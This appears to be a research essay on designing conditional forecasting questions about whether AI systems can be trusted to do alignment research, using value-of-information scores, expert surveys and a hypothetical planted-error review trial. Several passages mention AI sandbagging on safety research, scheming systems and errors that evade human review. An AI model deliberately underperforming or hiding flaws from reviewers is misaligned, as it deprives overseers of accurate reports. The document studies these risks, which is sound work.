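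The comparison favors the interview questions, because most of the 13 had already done well in the quick ratings. Nobody had chosen the platform questions for how informative they were about extinction, since people follow a question on a platform because they care about the answer or enjoy forecasting it. A fairer test would have first filtered all 265 AI questions that the institute collected from platforms with the same ratings.

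One person also had a large effect on the ranking. The top question due by 2030 was whether AI systems would cut large numbers of people off from their money, the vote, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. Its average score was 3.55%, but one superforecaster's answers gave it 25%. That person thought the event 0.5% likely and would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without them, the average would be about 0.5%. Two months earlier, the same person's quick answers had given the question a score of 1.8%. Across the 2030 questions, scores from the quick round and the careful round that followed had a correlation of only 0.03, although scores for questions with later dates were much more stable.

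The best-scoring platform question was whether OpenAI would announce by 30 June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, the goal of its Superalignment team. This is close to bootstrapping, but it scored only 0.28%. A "yes" would show that OpenAI was confident, not that it was right. A "no" would be even less useful. OpenAI disbanded the team before it could build its automated researcher, so a "no" next June would not show whether such a researcher would have worked. Only the superforecasters rated the question, so the low score does not show that alignment researchers would find it useless.

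### What experts wanted to know

Eleven experts rated some of the other questions. They put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The table shows how informative each group found six of the questions, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 | 14.7% | 0.4% |
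| By 2070, spending on AI is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| A machine matches human intelligence in a set test before 2040 | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI system because it sought power | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or other necessities | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| By 2030, specialists consider a cheap, extinction-level pathogen feasible | 0.2% | 1.4% |

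The experts learned most from questions about alignment, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms. Only four to six experts answered each question, and neither group showed a statistically significant difference between any two questions. The 2023 collaboration found the same pattern, but some people took part in both studies, so neither independently confirms the other.

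One of the institute's staff compared the experts' 31 suggestions on alignment with existing platform questions and found a close match for only two. The missing subjects included what AI developers think of alignment work.

Five people who had worked closely with such experts helped choose the questions for the careful round, but their rankings of the 2030 questions did not predict well how informative the experts would find them. A question about AI systems buying goods on their own, which the institute had picked at random from the bottom half of the list, came second among the 2030 questions in the experts' ratings.

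### A version for bootstrapping

None of the 75 questions is about whether people can trust AI systems to do alignment research, and none of the forecasting exercises in the earlier sections used conditional trees to study that question. METR's pilot survey came closest, but it was about how much AI will speed up AI research.

An exercise on bootstrapping would need an ultimate question that assumes a serious attempt, such as "Suppose a leading developer uses at least a fifth of its computing power for alignment research by AI agents, until it has a system that surpasses human experts at all such research. Will the plan fail?" The plan would count as failing if the developer deployed a scheming system, or gave up because it could not tell whether the next system was safe. The question could take many years to answer, but that matters little here as long as everyone understands it the same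 way.

The organisers could then proceed as follows:

1. Interview about 12 optimists and 12 pessimists, some from AI companies and some from outside. Ask each for events that would make them more hopeful as well as events that would worry them. The institute asked mostly about bad news.
2. Write one or two questions per interview. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this because their own version took so much work.
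3. Send every draft to both camps, and ask each for a "yes" that should not count and a "no" that should not count.
4. Have the participants themselves rate the questions, and ask them to rate some again a month later to see how much the scores vary by chance.
5. Take the four best questions and ask for a forecast under each of the 16 possible combinations of answers.

Seven of the institute's superforecasters did the last of these tasks for extinction risk. Their estimate would be 10.7 times as high if all four of their chosen events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. Two of the seven also raised their overall estimates about fourfold between the main survey and this one. They may have noticed something while working through the scenarios, or reacted to news in the months between the surveys.

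Finding raters may be the hardest part. The institute's experts were happy to talk for an hour but much less willing to rate questions afterwards. The organisers would have to pay raters well or ask for only a few careful ratings.

### A crux with numbers

Suppose the interviews produce this candidate: "In a blind trial by 2028, expert reviewers catch at least 90% of serious errors planted in AI-written alignment research." Bowkis and colleagues proposed a similar test. The table uses invented numbers to show what an optimist and a pessimist might say about it if both assume that someone runs the trial.

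| | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that reviewers catch 90% | 60% | 30% | |
| Chance that bootstrapping fails, now | 10% | 70% | 60 |
| If reviewers catch 90% | 6% | 50% | 44 |
| If they do not | 16% | 79% | 63 |

As in the 2023 collaboration, the last row follows from the others:

- Optimist: (10% − 0.6 × 6%) ÷ 0.4 = 16%
- Pessimist: (70% − 0.3 × 50%) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 79%

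The optimist expects the gap to shrink from 60 points to about 51 (0.6 × 44 + 0.4 × 63), and the pessimist expects about 57 (0.3 × 44 + 0.7 × 63). Each expects the narrowing to come from a change in the other's forecast. The optimist thinks the pessimist's forecast will probably fall, to about 61% on average, while the pessimist thinks the optimist's will rise to about 13% on average. If they agreed on how likely the reviewers were to succeed, neither would expect the trial to narrow the gap.

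A good result would leave the pessimist at 50%, still far from the optimist. The pessimist might think reviewers who find errors in today's papers won't be able to follow the arguments of much smarter agents. A bad result would widen the gap slightly, but it would also make both people more worried. A company deciding whether to hand over more of its safety work might care more about that increase in worry than about the gap.

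The value-of-information formula gives the crux a score of 4% of the maximum for the optimist and 6% for the pessimist. Real cruxes may score lower. The concerned group's best question for 2030 in the 2023 collaboration scored 2.4%.

By contrast, both would give the same answer to some questions, such as whether AI agents will beat human researchers on public alignment benchmarks by 2028. Agents have already outscored people on several such tasks, so both might give this a 98% chance. Even if a "no" would triple the optimist's forecast to 30%, a "yes" would lower it only from 10% to 9.6%. The pessimist, who never thought that benchmarks were the hard part, would stay at 70% either way. The two would almost certainly disagree about as much as before.

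### The same words, different meanings

The question that the experts rated highest, whether 2070 would arrive with no aligned artificial general intelligence, shows how wording can mislead. A "yes" would have led the experts to raise their estimate of extinction risk by about half, but the superforecasters to lower theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters took "yes" to mean that nobody had built general AI. The wording covers both a world full of misaligned systems and a world without general AI, and each group may have pictured a different one.

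The crux on planted errors has similar problems. A reviewer who objected to every paragraph would catch all the errors, so the rules need a limit on false alarms. They also need to define "serious". An error could count as serious if correcting it would reverse a paper's main conclusion.

The results also depend on who plants the errors. An optimist might plant mistakes that a careful reader would notice, such as a mislabelled control group, while a pessimist might build a false assumption into every experiment in a paper. The mistakes that agents make on their own may be harder to find than either kind, if training on human approval has removed the ones that reviewers notice. Organisers could let each camp plant half of the errors and report the results for each half separately. They could also include real errors that went unnoticed until after publication.

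A trial's result can fall on the wrong side of even a well-defined threshold by chance. Suppose the threshold is 90% and reviewers would catch 85% of such errors in the long run. In a trial with 50 planted errors, they would have about a 22% chance of catching 45 or more. With 500 errors, the chance of passing would be well under 1%. Organisers who can run only a small trial should ask participants how they would respond to several catch rates, such as 70%, 80% and 90%, so that results of 89% and 90% don't lead to opposite conclusions.

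The rules also have to cover what happens if nobody runs the trial. It would be better to cancel the question than to count this as a "no", because a "no" could then mean either that the trial had a negative result or that it never took place. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone runs the trial, regardless of whether bootstrapping works. If no trial counted as a "no", the optimist's chance of a "yes" would be 30%, and a "no" would raise their forecast of failure to only about 12%, instead of 16%.

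### Answers that come too late

Experts in the conditional trees study learned far more from questions about the distant future. Questions due between 2040 and 2070 scored 5.9% on average, compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030. This was one of the few differences the small sample could support. The result is discouraging for anyone who wants to settle a dispute soon, because the events that would change experts' minds most may come after developers have made the important decisions.

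The deadline in the invented crux, "by 2028", could mean before the year begins or before it ends. OpenAI's target date for a full automated AI researcher, March 2028, falls between the two. The difference could matter because a trial that finished in December 2028 might come after agents had already taken over much of the work it was meant to assess.

McCaslin and colleagues had planned to ask everyone about 2030, 2050 and 2070, but soon let interviewees choose other dates because those years did not suit people who expected rapid progress. For bootstrapping, organisers could use milestones instead of years, such as requiring a result before any company lets AI agents write most of the safety assessment for a new model.

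They could also run the same trial on each new generation of agents. If reviewers caught 95% of the errors in one generation's papers, 91% in the next and 84% in the one after that, developers would see a problem growing before it became severe. Optimists and pessimists could forecast how the catch rate will change, since that change is direct evidence about whether success with weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. If the rate held steady, a pessimist who had predicted a steep fall should become less confident, though the next generation could still be unsafe.

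### Judges with a stake in the answer

Many questions about alignment have no outside measure, so someone has to decide the answer. One question in the institute's set depends on whether Joe Carlsmith says he is at least 90% confident that a certain kind of advanced AI exists. Others depend on the leaders of Redwood Research or Anthropic. These people know the subject well, but some have a public position or a product to defend.

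A vote among researchers would not remove the problem. To count as aligned under the question about 2070, a system must convince safety researchers as well as perform well on tests. The median researcher must be at least 75% confident that it is truly aligned, and fewer than 10% may be less than 50% confident. If 15% of the field rejected every such claim on theoretical grounds, no system could qualify, however safe it was. If optimists were a large majority of the panel, an unsafe system could qualify.

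Longer rules help only to a point. A set of forecasting questions from February 2026 includes *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging*, with a deadline at the end of 2027. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. The rules run to about 400 words and define the companies, the models and the behaviour, but the answer still depends on whether one of five companies or four auditing bodies confirms a case. If none does, the answer is "no", even if a model sandbagged and nobody detected it, or a company detected it and kept quiet. Frmsaul's report that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra underperforming on safety research would not be enough by itself, because OpenAI or an auditor would also have to describe the underperformance as strategic, in pursuit of a hidden goal.

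An advantage of the trial with planted errors is that the people who plant them can write down where the errors are before the reviewers start, so nobody has to argue afterwards about whether a passage was wrong. For questions that need judgement, each camp could name one judge and the two judges could choose a third. Organisers could also hide from the judges which company's agents wrote a paper.

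### What a single probability hides

Two people can give the same probability even though one has studied strong evidence on both sides and the other knows almost nothing. The CSET paper *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes measures that distinguish these cases.

Belief, in this technical sense, is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it will not. For the die, the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6, and the difference between them, 3/6, is the ignorance.

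An expert can express all this with three numbers that add up to one: evidence for, evidence against and ignorance. The probability is the evidence for divided by the sum of the evidence for and against. The table applies this to the optimist and the pessimist from the worked crux, again with invented numbers.

| | Evidence that bootstrapping fails | Evidence that it works | Ignorance | Probability of failure |
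|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 10% |
| Pessimist | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 70% |

These two people find the case against bootstrapping equally strong, but they disagree about the case for it and about how much anyone knows. Another argument about how the plan could fail would not address their dispute, but a successful experiment that the pessimist accepted as relevant might do a lot to resolve it. Lohn shows that even the two camps in the 2023 collaboration, whose median estimates differed by a factor of 250, could in principle have had the same Belief in catastrophe. The organisers did not ask about this, so nobody knows whether they did.

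The new measures cause trouble when an analyst combines several experts' answers. Suppose two experts claim no ignorance. One assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, and the other assigns 20% and 80%. Multiplying their figures gives 3% for both expecting a catastrophe (0.15 × 0.20), 68% for neither expecting one (0.85 × 0.80), and 29% for the two contradicting each other. Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility both come to 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. A government official could be told that the Plausibility of a catastrophe is 4.2% or 32%, depending on which rule the analyst prefers.

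Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. Alignment researchers have mostly read the same papers, so combining their answers with either rule would count the same evidence several times. Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging for such cases.

Forecasters also have far more practice with probabilities. Organisers can reward honest probabilities with a scoring rule and compare them with what happens. The value-of-information formula and the check that someone's forecasts are consistent both need probabilities. Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for them and to add two questions: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it will not?

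Conditional forecasts already show some of the ignorance that a single probability doesn't. Suppose two researchers both give bootstrapping a 50% chance of failing and the reviewers in the trial a 50% chance of succeeding. Depending on the result, one would move to 48% or 52%, and the other to 20% or 80%. The second researcher considers the trial important new evidence, while the first either already has a great deal of evidence or thinks the trial is irrelevant. Lohn's two extra questions could help show which. They take a minute or two to answer, so an exercise on bootstrapping could include them alongside the usual probabilities.

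### Finding questions with language models

Researchers could also look for cruxes in what people have already said. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, in which many guests discuss the risks of AI. The procedure has several steps:

1. The models summarise what each guest said about AI and break it down into conclusions and the premises behind them.
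2. They label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They also add premises that the guest never stated but that the argument needs.
3. They pair each hopeful conclusion with each worried one and look for premises that cannot both be true.
4. They separate root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled.

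Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, do each task separately, and GPT-4.1 compares their work with the source and produces the final version.

This gave 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each pair from two different people. The table compares the kinds of premises the speakers used with the kinds they disagreed about.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
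|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Value judgements | 17% | 11% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. Their other root disagreement is over the factual question of whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technology is relevant when there may be no second chance.

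Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing the models had invented. That supports the accuracy of the extraction, but a model could summarise two speakers correctly and still be wrong about where they disagree. Koçak and colleagues also point out that people might clarify or concede a point in a real conversation, and that the reasons they give in public may differ from the ones that persuaded them.

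Researchers could apply the method to written debates about bootstrapping, including the 2022 interviews, Leike's exchange with Pfau and Hubinger's with Garriga-Alonso. They could then ask the participants whether the models had found the right points of disagreement. This would take less work than two dozen new interviews and would include people who have no time for one. But a list of conflicting premises does not show how likely each participant thinks a premise is, or how much their view would change if it proved false. The organisers would still have to ask them for those numbers.

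Language models can also help write the questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a system that generated 1,499 forecasting questions and resolved them several months later. The paper estimates that about 96% of the questions were clear and checkable, a higher rate than on Metaculus, and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. Questions about alignment may be harder because many depend on expert judgement or on what companies choose to disclose.

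Clear questions can still be uninformative. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a system that turns research papers into forecasting questions. It narrowed more than 300 candidates from six sources, including work on the automation of AI research, to 16 questions. A full run typically costs $15–30. Language models review the questions critically and look for loopholes in the wording. The system selects for questions that are uncertain, important, neglected and possible to answer from public sources, but it does not check whether an answer would change anyone's mind about a larger question. Organisers of an exercise on bootstrapping could add that check by asking one optimist and one pessimist for quick conditional forecasts on each draft question, then dropping those whose answers would change neither person's mind.
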